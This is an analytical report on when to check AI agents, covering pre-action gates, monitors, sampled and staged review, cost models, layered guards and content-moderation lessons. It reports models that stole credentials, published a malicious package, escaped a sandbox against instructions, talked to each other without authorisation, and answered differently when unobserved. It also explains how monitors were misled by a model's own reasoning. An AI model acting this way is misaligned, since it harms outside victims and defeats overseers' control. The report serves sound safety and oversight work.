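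The January incident took about seven months to find. Anthropic's first search had left out some transcripts of runs with internet access, and staff found the omitted transcripts while gathering material for METR to investigate. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

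By July there was little left to stop. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 had taken passwords and other credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems had installed it. PyPI's security system removed the package within an hour, weeks or months before Anthropic knew it existed. Anthropic could still tell the victims, help them repair the damage and change its tests. The victims could replace stolen credentials, but nobody could reverse the intrusions.

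Even a review at the end of the Mythos 5 run would have been late. The model published the package around action 1,400 and used credentials stolen from a security company over the next 160 actions. The model was preparing another package when the session timed out after action 1,881.

### What the slower investigation added

In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had mostly mistaken real systems for part of a simulation. It revised that view in September. It still blamed the open internet connection, but it also found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task recklessly.

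The evidence came from experiments that require a complete record of the run. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of these results came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also restarted the model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge the possibility but did not significantly change its actions. Telling it outright that a server was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An investigator who had read only the model's reasoning could easily have excused its actions on the grounds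 that it thought it was in a simulation, as Anthropic more or less did in July.

Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught three of the incidents.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Result from the after-the-fact monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions, so would probably have missed the incident |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
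| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but mainly because the model had noticed and described the harm |

The monitor that reviewed the finished work had more evidence but still missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

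Removing the reasoning from every record would make the monitor miss other incidents. For the internal research model, the monitor flagged nothing in the messages, tool calls or results, so only the reasoning revealed the incident. An operator could run the monitor on each record with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

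Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. For this danger, the company has moved its main check from after the action to before it.

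### What a random sample can and cannot do

An operator can estimate how many runs were harmful by reviewing a random sample, which takes less work than reviewing every run. Suppose it reviews 5,000 of its 100,000 runs in a month and finds 10 harmful ones. The estimated rate is 0.2%, or about 200 harmful runs that month, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 100 to 370.

Reviewing a random sample of completed runs can also reveal a gate's miss rate. If the sample suggests that about 200 harmful runs got through in a month, and the gate correctly stopped another 300, then it missed about 200 of 500, or 40%. Unlike a test set built from known incidents, a random sample includes misses that nobody noticed at the time, provided the reviewer recognises them. If the reviewer overlooks half of the harmful runs it reads, the number that got through is closer to 400 than 200.

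Sampling prevents almost nothing by itself. The operator can repair the damage from the 10 harmful runs it found, but about 190 others remain undiscovered. The sample has a 95% chance of missing a single disastrous run. Even if the reviewers find no harmful runs among 5,000, the operator can be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 60 in the whole month.

The chances are better when the same fault keeps recurring. If it affects k runs, the chance that at least one is in a 5% sample is:

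1 − 0.95ᵏ

If a fault occurs in 5% of runs, a random sample of 14 runs has about a 51% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 45 has about a 90% chance. Reviewing a random sample will therefore reveal a common fault fairly quickly, and the operator can then search all the records for the same pattern.

Operators can also sample riskier activity at a higher rate. Anthropic's main monitor reads 25% of the requests that contain consequential tool calls from the company's most common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Each request contains the run so far, so a long run gives the monitor several chances to read about an early mistake. If requests are sampled independently, a run with ten requests at the 25% rate has a 94% chance of being sampled at least once. A run with 100 requests at the 0.2% rate has an 18% chance.

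Anthropic makes a related argument for relying partly on later review. It expects that a model that attacked once would probably do so again, which would give monitors a second chance. Suppose a model has n opportunities and attacks at each with probability p. The chance of exactly one attack is:

n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If a model has probability p of attacking at each of n opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. Anthropic correctly concludes that a model is more likely than not to attack either never or at least twice, but much of that probability comes from models that never attack. At p = 1/n, the chance of no attack is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Among models that attack at all, 58% would therefore attack only once. A second chance to catch a model is likely only if it attacks more often than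 this, and it doesn't help if the first attack does permanent damage.

### Reviewing finished work before it takes effect

Some finished work has no effect until somebody releases it. A programming agent can change a separate copy of the code, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main version. The reviewer can read the entire change and run it before deciding. If the change can't be merged until the review is complete, the review acts as a gate, much like Cordon's check on the actions it holds back. Engineers call this *staging*.

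The shop could do the same. The agent would produce a file listing the forty records it proposes to delete, with the reason for each. Separate software would delete them only after a review. The reviewer could check the list against dates of birth and open orders while every account still exists.

OpenAI uses an automated reviewer to read every internal pull request. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole codebase and run code. Many earlier systems gave their reviewers only the changed lines and a little context, which is faster but hides how a change interacts with the rest of the program.

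They also accepted some extra misses in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. In their account, a comment is worth making if this value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a reviewer's comment has an 80% chance of being correct, takes five minutes to check and wastes another ten if it is wrong. If it would prevent an hour of repairs, it saves an expected 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes. If it would prevent only two minutes of repairs, it loses more than five minutes on average, and the reviewer should leave it out. The same calculation would justify many more false alarms for a change to a payment system, where a missed bug could waste thousands of hours.

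The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for comments on code that people wrote. Across all of OpenAI's use, the rate is 52.7%. These rates don't measure how many serious bugs the reviewer misses, and some of the ignored comments may have been right.

Checking code can take much less computation than writing it. In a test on bugs that people had already confirmed, Codex's reviewer found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When it had less time to think, its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on human code. Codex's writer and reviewer are the same underlying model, so they may share blind spots, or the writer may learn to avoid the reviewer's checks. Trębacz and colleagues have no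 direct measure of this, but they are somewhat reassured by the similar results on code from people and from Codex. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

Staging prevents only harm that would start with the release. If an agent sends customer data to a stranger while testing a change, rejecting the change does not bring the data back. Submitting the work can itself be harmful. OpenAI told its long-running model to post the results of a programming contest entry only to Slack, the company's internal chat service. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and opened a pull request on the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

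### Whether later penalties can deter

A review that comes too late to prevent harm may still discourage the next offence. People can anticipate being caught, and they have money, jobs and reputations to lose. In a simple model, a person who cares only about the expected cost will refrain if:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from the offence

To deter an employee who could gain $100 by fiddling an expense claim and faces a 5% chance of an audit, the penalty would have to be above $2,000. Raising the audit rate to 50% would lower the necessary penalty to $200. Firms respond to similar incentives, though a large firm may treat a fine as a business cost, and the manager who took the risk may have left by the time the fine arrives.

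Deterrence can work on the companies that build and run agents. If they had to pay for every break-in by a model under test, they would have a stronger reason to confirm beforehand that the test was offline. But a company that expects punishment for whatever it discovers also has a reason not to look. Casar's letter says that an OpenAI team saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it. Penalties would need to be heavier for companies that conceal incidents or fail to investigate them than for those that disclose them promptly.

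The prospect of review might have a similar effect on a model, because models respond to cues about who is watching. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 partway through its run, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. A model that adjusts its answers to an audience might also adjust its actions if its prompt said that someone would review them. However, the experiment measured only what the model admitted, and the prospect of an audience made it less candid. Anthropic also worries that models may recognise tests and behave better only during them.

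There are stronger reasons to doubt that a model can be deterred as a person can. It has no salary or savings to lose, and a penalty imposed after a run can't change what it did during that run. The next copy starts with no trace of the episode unless someone includes it in a later prompt or in training. An operator can still prevent further harm by shutting down a misbehaving agent or withdrawing its access, whether or not the threat of this ever influenced the agent.

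The nearest equivalent to a penalty for an AI agent is training that makes a behaviour less likely. But if developers penalise only what a monitor detects, the model may learn to avoid detection. When Anthropic added a monitor for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the design to avoid rewarding evasion. It also tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, because that could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

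Rewarding the right behaviour directly looks more promising. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and rewards the model only if it accepts failure and leaves the obstacle alone. It removed early versions from Mythos 5's training and now regards that as a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained on a wider range of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

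## The cost of delay and how to choose a timing

Reviewing a run after it ends does not delay the agent, whereas a gate makes the agent wait at every action it examines. If an agent makes 200 tool calls and a guard model takes 1.5 seconds to check each one, the run takes five minutes longer. A person who is already at the prompt and takes 30 seconds per call adds 100 minutes. A person who checks their messages every ten minutes also keeps the agent waiting an average of five minutes before they start reading, so 20 prompts would add about 110 minutes.

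### How long current checks take

The 1.5-second figure is realistic for a guard model that explains its decisions. *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) timed a small guard that decides whether to run an action, ask the user or refuse. The guard took 1.57 seconds per step, on top of the 3.75 seconds the agent needed. Much of the guard's time goes into writing an average of 78 tokens, including a reason and sometimes a question for the user. Llama Guard 3, an older guard model from Meta, took 0.15 seconds on the same hardware because it wrote only three tokens. Returning only a verdict is much faster, but it doesn't tell a blocked agent why the action was refused.

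Zheng and colleagues measured 0.6 seconds per check for StepGuard. Their test tasks needed about four checks each, which took 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the time per task. The table applies these and other measured times to a run of 200 checked calls. The measurements come from different hardware and test cases, so the table gives only a rough idea of the range.

| Check | Time per check | Added to 200 calls |
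|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, verdict only | 0.15 s | 30 s |
| StepGuard | 0.6 s | 2 min |
| Agent-Sentry's language model judge | 1.2 s | 4 min |
| Safety Sentry | 1.57 s | 5 min 14 s |
| A person at the prompt (assumed) | 30 s | 100 min |

Guards that query a model several times are much slower than those that query it once. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compared guards for robots and other agents that act in physical settings. Guards that made a single model call per check added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds to a task, while one made entirely of fixed rules added practically no time. Those that held a debate between models, or reasoned at length about the scene or each movement, added 7.6 to 22.8 seconds. Mou and colleagues found that one check by AGrail, a guard that is itself an agent, took about eight times as long as one by a guard model. AGrail was also less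 accurate on their general-purpose tests.

A check that delays an agent by five minutes can be too slow for someone watching the screen, but the delay hardly matters to someone who has left the agent running overnight.

### Checking fewer actions

The usual way to reduce the delay is to use a slow check only where a fast one can't decide. If a run has n actions, the fast check takes t₁ seconds, and a share q of the actions goes on to a slow check that takes t₂ seconds, then:

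total delay = n × (t₁ + q × t₂)

Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, show how small q can be. Their system defends agents against planted instructions. A fast classifier looks at the sequence of actions and at where each value in a tool call came from, such as the user's request or a stranger's email. If the classifier can't decide, the software looks up the value in a list of trusted ones. Only the remaining cases, 3.1% of actions in their main test, go to a language model, which takes 1.2 seconds to judge each one. An average run has two checked actions, so judging both would add 2.4 seconds, whereas judging only the uncertain ones added 0.073 seconds.

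This had little effect on accuracy. The full system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs, compared with 95.4% and 98.0% for the language model alone. But the classifier had been trained on earlier runs of the same agents. On a different set of tasks, with patterns absent from its training data, the system allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs. An operator whose agents do new kinds of work every week should expect either more wrongly blocked work or more use of the slow check.

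Simple rules about risk can also shorten the 200-call run. If 140 of the 200 calls are file reads or project edits, which Claude Code runs without consulting its guard model, the other 60 take 90 seconds to check. Also sending two irreversible calls to a person adds another minute. The total is two and a half minutes, compared with 100 minutes if a person approves every call.

### Blocking and parallel checks

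Another way to save time is to let the work start before the check finishes. A *blocking check* holds the agent until the check passes. A *parallel check* runs alongside the work, and the software cancels the work if the check raises a flag. If the check takes c seconds and the work takes a seconds, the total time is c + a seconds with a blocking check and the longer of the two with a parallel one. For a four-second reply, a 1.5-second check adds 1.5 seconds if it blocks and no time if it runs in parallel.

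In OpenAI's software kit for agents, checks on the user's request run in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may use tokens or run tools before such a check flags a problem. The check happens only once, so running it in parallel saves at most 1.5 seconds in a long run of 200 calls, while exposing the user to whatever the agent does in that time. The default makes more sense for a chatbot that answers in a few seconds and has no tools.

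Checks that a developer attaches to a tool can run before every call and block it. These checks don't cover the kit's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and patching files, so a developer who uses those tools needs another safeguard, such as an approval prompt or a sandbox.

Starting early is safe only if the software can discard everything the agent does before the verdict. It can usually discard a drafted reply or edits to a private copy of a file, but not a sent email. Even a request to fetch a web page can be unsafe, because the address may contain a customer's data.

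*SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures what can go wrong in a related setting, where a system speeds up agents by guessing the next tool call from the user's earlier calls. Software could run the guessed call while the model is still writing the real one, and discard the result if the guess was wrong. But if a user paid one person yesterday and wants to pay someone else today, running the guess pays the wrong person.

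The simulation compared three policies on streams of 400 calls, in which 45% of calls used tools with irreversible effects. The figures are averages per stream.

| Policy | Wrong irreversible actions | Calls started early without irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Start every guessed call early | 124 | 255 |
| Start an irreversible call early only if confidence is high | 40 | 244 |
| Never start an irreversible call early | 0 | 214 |

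The zero follows from the rule, so the useful result is how many harmless early starts the policy gave up. The strictest policy gave up 41 of 255, or about one in six, and those calls still ran once the model had confirmed them. The simulation also shows why a confidence score is a poor substitute for the rule. The system measured confidence by how closely a new request resembled an old one, but a request to pay a different person looks almost identical to yesterday's request. On real test data, some wrong guesses scored as high as 0.9995 out of 1.

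Song and colleagues also point out that the test should be whether an action's effect can be undone, not whether repeating the action is harmless. Deleting a file twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss.

### An expected-cost model

A gate costs time on every action, while a review costs more when something goes wrong. A simple model can compare the two. It applies to one type of action at a time and uses these quantities:

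| Symbol | Meaning | Value used here |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of actions that are harmful | 0.001 |
| H | Cost of a harmful action if nobody prevents or repairs it | varies |
| w | Cost of waiting for the gate, per action | $0.01 |
| f | Share of harmless actions that the gate blocks | 0.004 |
| b | Cost of blocking a harmless action | $5 |
| r | Share of harmful actions that the gate catches | 0.9 |
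| k | Cost of reviewing one action afterwards | $0.002 |
| s | Share of harm that the review detects | 0.9 |
| u | Share of detected harm that can still be undone | varies |

The expected cost per action is:

gate = w + (1 − p) × f × b + p × (1 − r) × H

review = k + p × H × (1 − s × u)

The gate's cost consists of waiting, false alarms and the harm it misses. A review costs k plus any harm it fails to detect or detects too late to repair. With no check, the expected cost is p × H.

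Most of the values are illustrative. The false alarm rate comes from Anthropic's measurements of auto mode, and one cent is the cost of 1.5 seconds of someone's time at $24 an hour. Most false alarms only lead to a retry, but some end useful work. If 19 in 20 cost ten cents each and the twentieth loses work worth $100, the average cost of a false alarm is about $5.

For an email that would do $500 of harm if sent to the wrong person, the gate costs $0.01 for waiting, $0.02 for false alarms and $0.05 for missed harm, or $0.08 in total. A review after the fact can't recall the email, so u is zero and the cost is $0.002 + 0.001 × $500, or about $0.50.

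| Action | H | u | No check | Gate | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file under version control | $20 | 0.95 | $0.02 | $0.03 | $0.005 |
| Email | $500 | 0 | $0.50 | $0.08 | $0.50 |
| Deletion from a production database | $100,000 | 0.2 | $100 | $10 | $82 |

For the file edit, review costs about a sixth as much as a gate. The gate costs more than having no check, because it adds three cents to prevent an expected loss of two. For the email and the deletion, the gate is much cheaper. Reviewing the email does nothing to limit the harm from that email, though it may help the operator prevent the next one, a benefit the model leaves out.

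### What would change each answer

Rearranging the two formulas shows when a gate is cheaper than a review:

p × H × (r − s × u) > w + (1 − p) × f × b − k

The left side is the additional harm the gate prevents. The right side is how much more the gate costs than a review, which is about $0.028 with the values above.

For the file edit, the gate becomes cheaper if the harm exceeds about $620 or if more than 3% of edits are harmful. An edit to a payment system's settings that takes effect immediately could easily exceed that amount of harm. Losing the version history would not by itself make the gate cheaper, because reviewing a $20 edit with u at zero still costs less, at $0.022.

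The best time to check the email depends most on the false alarm rate and on who does the checking. If the gate blocked more than about 9% of harmless emails, review would be cheaper. Some gates blocked that large a share of permitted actions when users didn't state their limits, so an operator can't assume that a gate is worth its cost when requests are vague. A person who spends 30 seconds checking each email costs $0.20 per email at the same $24 an hour. If they catch 90% of the harmful emails and have the same false alarm rate as the guard model, the total cost is $0.27 per email, which is still worth paying. If they catch only 13.6%, as the paid testers did with dangerous commands, the total rises to $0.65, and the shop would do better with no check.

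The choice also depends on how much harm each email could do. Review is cheaper than a gate when the harm is below about $31 per harmful email, so a shop might reasonably let an agent send routine delivery notices without a gate. The shop could also hold outgoing messages for an hour and review them before they are sent. If reviewers could cancel 94% of the harmful emails they detected, this would cost about the same as the gate, and the agent would not have to wait.

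For the production deletion, no plausible change makes review cheaper than the gate. The gate saves about $72 per deletion, so even a slow approval by an expensive specialist costs little by comparison. Better recovery is most useful here as a second defence. If the database host keeps deleted data for two days and u rises to 0.95, review alone costs $14.50, still more than the gate. Using both costs about $1.50 if the review detects 90% of the harm the gate missed. That rate is optimistic if the two checks have the same weaknesses.

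The model can also set a gate's threshold. If a gate estimates that an action has probability q of being harmful, blocking it is worthwhile when q × H > (1 − q) × b, or:

q > b / (b + H)

With b at $5, the threshold is 20% for the file edit, 1% for the email and 0.005% for the deletion. If a later review would undo most of the damage, the threshold for the file edit rises to 63%. A single threshold for all three would be badly wrong for at least two of them. A guard's estimates are unlikely to be accurate down to 0.005%, so it makes sense to send every production deletion to a person.

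Safety Sentry has an adjustable threshold of this kind. It runs an action without asking the user only when its score for running the action, relative to asking, is high enough. The threshold that best balanced unnecessary questions against missed ones was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a structured database and 0.38 for a ticketing service. Chen and colleagues counted both errors equally. An operator who also considered how severe the harm could be would probably set the thresholds further apart.

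### When the check itself fails

Claude Code blocks an action when its guard model returns no answer, and OpenAI advises doing the same for cybersecurity agents when a review times out. But OpenAI's library of ready-made checks lets the agent continue by default when a check can't run. A developer who mistypes the guard model's name could therefore leave the agent running without the check. A stricter setting stops the agent with an error.

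Suppose a check is unavailable for one action in a hundred. Letting those actions through adds 0.01 × p × r × H to the average cost, and blocking them adds about 0.01 × b. Blocking adds five cents for either the email or the deletion, while letting the action through adds half a cent for the email and 90 cents for the deletion. It is therefore cheaper to let the email through and block the deletion. The two policies cost the same when H is about $5,600. This calculation assumes that the check fails by accident. An attacker who can overload the check will send the harmful action at that moment, which makes p higher than one in a thousand.

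### What the model leaves out

In the model, a correct block costs nothing. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with added guardrails. They recorded a gain in safety in 129 runs, but in 55 runs the intervention kept the agent from completing some harmless work. Some of those losses came with a gain in safety, as when the agent abandoned a whole task after a guardrail had rightly blocked one part of it. Counting such losses would add less than half a cent at b = $5 if one action in a thousand is harmful, but it would matter much more for an agent that attackers target constantly.

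The model also uses an average for H, but a company that would go bankrupt after losing its database should not treat a 0.1% chance of a $100,000 loss as equivalent to a certain loss of $100. It should pay more for the gate than the formula suggests, or keep the agent away from the database.

The review formula also covers interrupts if u includes harm that has not yet happened. If a monitor stops the customer-records run after the twelfth of forty emails, it prevents 28 of them, so u is 0.7 even though none of the first twelve can be recalled. The value of u falls with every email sent, so a slow monitor may be worth little more than a review.

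### Before the act, after the act, after the harm

Economists have also asked when the law should intervene. *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies methods of enforcement partly by when they intervene. Shavell's later chapter, *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003), sets out three stages at which the state can act. It can prevent an act, for instance by fencing off a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can punish the act whether or not harm follows, for instance by fining a hotel that operates without sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and then make the person responsible pay.

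A gate corresponds to the first stage, reviewing every run for policy breaches to the second, and investigating only after a complaint to the third. Waiting for complaints requires fewer reviews but depends on people noticing the harm. If users notice only half of the harmful file edits, this approach costs about $0.011 per edit with the values above, roughly twice as much as reviewing every edit. Shavell mentions that a fuller model would include a series of acts, such as brandishing a gun and then firing it. Stopping someone between the two acts is equivalent to an interrupt.

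He gives three considerations for choosing a stage, one of which is information. If the state doesn't know how dangerous an exposed live wire is, it is better to penalise the harm than to guess at a rule beforehand. A gate that can't determine whether two customers are the same person similarly lacks information, and its r in the model is low. But this argument favours a late check only if the damage can be repaired, because after an irreversible deletion the information comes too late to undo the harm.

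Administrative cost also affects the choice of timing. Fencing a reservoir costs less than guarding it, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be, in Shavell's words, "absurdly expensive". Asking a person to approve all 200 tool calls is much like putting an officer in every car.

The last consideration is whether penalties deter. They deter poorly when offenders are hard to catch or can't pay, which makes prevention more attractive. It is also doubtful that penalties deter an AI model, so late intervention loses one of the main advantages it has in law. Other things being equal, the case for prevention is therefore stronger for agents than for people.

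Companies that deploy agents can still respond to penalties. Shavell gives the example of an act that earns someone $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A penalty that applies only after harm deters this person only if they have at least $500 to lose, while a penalty for the act itself works on someone with only $50. By the same reasoning, a small company that couldn't pay for a destroyed database might still respond to a modest fine for running an agent on that database without a gate.

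### Layers that miss the same cases

Two gates that each miss 10% of harmful actions will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. Usually some actions are hard for both, so the second gate catches fewer than 90% of the first one's misses.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured the overlap on 560 actions that a gate should block. The test used four language models as judges and 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text.

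| Pair of gates | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if unrelated | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The second judge caught only 30 of the 59 actions that the first one missed, whereas the rules caught 52 of the 59 that their partner missed. Yang expresses this as the number of unrelated layers that would give the same result:

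equivalent layers = ln(share that every layer misses) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers, compared with about two layers for the rules and the judge.

How much two layers' mistakes overlap can decide whether the second is worth its cost. After the first gate, the remaining expected harm from an email is five cents. A second guard model with the same waiting time and false alarm rate costs three cents, because its false alarms add to the first gate's. It would save about 4.5 cents if its mistakes were unrelated to the first gate's, but with the overlap that Yang measured, it would save only about 2.5 cents, less than it costs. For the production deletion, the same overlap would reduce the savings from about $9 to about $5, and the second model would still be well worth its cost.

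People can also miss what a guard model misses. If an approver caught 6 of every 116 actions the gate missed, like the testers in Anthropic's study, a routine approval after the gate would save about 52 cents per production deletion and cost 20 cents of the approver's time. A specialist who caught half of the gate's misses would save $5 per deletion.

Using a second judge from another company helps less than one might hope. Yang found no clear advantage for pairs of judges from different vendors once the records of which model had answered were reliable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites work by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as unrelated errors would have. Different vendors train on much of the same public text. Some cases may also be hard for any model, and Yang could not determine from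 the data how much of the overlap in errors came from that.

A gate's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang added rules about cloud services to the fixed set, the set's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1% under a stricter way of counting, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. An operator choosing a second layer should test it on the first layer's misses.

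Pairing the judge with fixed rules doesn't always work well, either. On a separate set of actions involving cloud systems, which the original rules did not target, the rules missed 52.9%. When they miss that many, it helps little that their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. An attacker who knows the rules can also write a command that avoids them all, and Yang did not test such an attacker. The figure of two layers is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 2.5, because the rules and the judge shared only seven misses.

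A test can make a weak layer look effective by counting referrals to a person as catches. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of the actions if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if someone competent answers the referrals, and the operator should then add that person's time to w.

Every layer in this test checked actions before they ran. A later review has more evidence, so it might catch more of what the first gate missed than a second gate would.

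## What content moderation shows about timing

Social media platforms have intervened at all three points for years. They check some posts before anyone can see them, cut off live videos partway through, and remove or correct posts afterwards. Some of the evidence on these interventions comes from randomised trials on ordinary users, which are rare in research on agents.

### Matching uploads against known files

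*Hash matching* is a gate for material that someone has already banned. Software converts an image or video into a short identifier, called a hash, and compares it with stored hashes of banned files. Ofcom's *The Buffalo Attack* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator, lists detecting copyright violations, child sexual abuse images and terrorist videos among the uses of hash matching. A person has to judge a file only once, and the software can then block every copy it recognises.

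The method faced a severe test in March 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack on Facebook. Facebook removed the original video and hashed it. Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, reported that the company removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours and blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload. The other 300,000 or so were visible for a time before Facebook removed them. (Ofcom's report treats the 1.2 million as additional to the 1.5 million, which is a misreading.)

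Facebook blocked about 80% of the copies it found. The share of all copies it blocked was lower, because that figure leaves out the ones it never found. Rosen explains in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that so many got past the matching software because people filmed their screens, websites re-cut the footage, and a core group kept editing the video to defeat detection. Facebook eventually blocked more than 800 visually distinct versions, some of which it could recognise only by their soundtrack.

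Hash matching cannot stop the first upload of a harmful file, and a mistaken entry in the hash database blocks harmless files. Ofcom warns that when companies share a database, each mistake affects every site that uses it.

An agent's operator can use the same method against known malicious software or the text of a known attack. It would not have helped in the customer-records run, because the deletion was an ordinary command that would not have matched anything on a list of known threats.

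### Asking the author to reconsider

Platforms rarely have enough people to judge each piece of new material before it appears. On Reddit, volunteers moderate their own communities with the help of AutoModerator, a program that removes posts matching rules they have written. Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2024) write in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* that broad rules remove posts unfairly, while reading everything by hand can overwhelm the moderators. Paid moderators are also short of time. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite an estimate that each moderator at the large platforms handles 600 to 800 claims a day, which leaves 36 to 48 seconds per claim in an eight-hour shift.

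Users can do some of the moderation themselves before they post. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt on Twitter, where all three worked at the time. When a user tried to send a reply that a classifier rated as offensive, Twitter showed the text again and let the user send, edit or delete it. The trial ran for six weeks in early 2021 with 219,052 users, a random half of whom received the prompts.

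Users who got prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts don't seem to have discouraged people from taking part. Users sent 69% of the flagged replies as written, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive, 3 became more offensive and 60 stayed the same. In 18 of those 60, the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks.

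Users cancelled or toned down about 17% of the replies that triggered a prompt, so the effect on those replies was larger than 6.4%. But users in the group without prompts sent about six offensive replies each and wrote only about two that would have qualified for a prompt, presumably in part because nobody could receive more than two prompts a day.

Repetition weakened the effect, as it does with permission requests for agents. Users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. But some of the benefit lasted. The group that received prompts had 12.9% fewer users who wrote at least five qualifying replies during the trial.

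Reddit's Post Guidance tells users while they are still writing if their post breaks a rule set by moderators, such as one requiring every title to end with a question mark. It can also block the post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues randomly assigned 97,616 users in 33 communities to have the feature or not.

| Outcome | Change with Post Guidance |
|---|---|
| Posts submitted | −13% |
| Posts still up after 72 hours | +5.8% |
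| Posts reported by users | −9.4% |
| Posts removed by AutoModerator | −34.9% |
| Posts removed by human moderators | +2.7% (not statistically significant) |

People submitted fewer posts, but more of them stayed up. Similarly, agents that were told why a guard model had blocked them could correct the problem and finish the task. The last row shows that moderators removed about as many posts by hand as before, so the feature probably did more to prevent breaches that a text pattern can detect than those that need judgement. The communities had also volunteered for the trial, so their moderators may have been unusually willing to write good rules.

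### The free-expression objection

Lawyers call a rule that stops speech before publication a *prior restraint*, and courts, especially in the United States, have traditionally distrusted such rules more than punishment afterwards. When a platform deletes a published post, some readers have already seen it and can dispute the decision, but perhaps only the author knows about a post that was blocked beforehand, and the author has to get it released. Delay can do as much damage as refusal, for example if a moderator approves the announcement of a protest the day after the protest.

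Haste also makes mistakes more likely. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how France's Constitutional Council struck down the Loi Avia, which would have given platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts. The Council did so partly because illegality is often not obvious and the deadline left no time to wait for a judge. The law applied to posts already online, and the same objection is stronger against a gate that has only seconds to decide whether an AI agent may act.

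In *The Digital Services Act*, Allen makes the related objection that the act, the European Union's current law on platforms, may encourage companies to remove truthful and legal posts. Figures that Truong and colleagues take from a free-speech group appear to support this worry. Of the comments that disappeared from Facebook and YouTube in three countries over two weeks in 2023, between 87.5% and 99.7% were legal. But the figures don't show how many removals were mistakes, because users probably deleted some of the comments themselves, and platforms also have rules against some legal speech.

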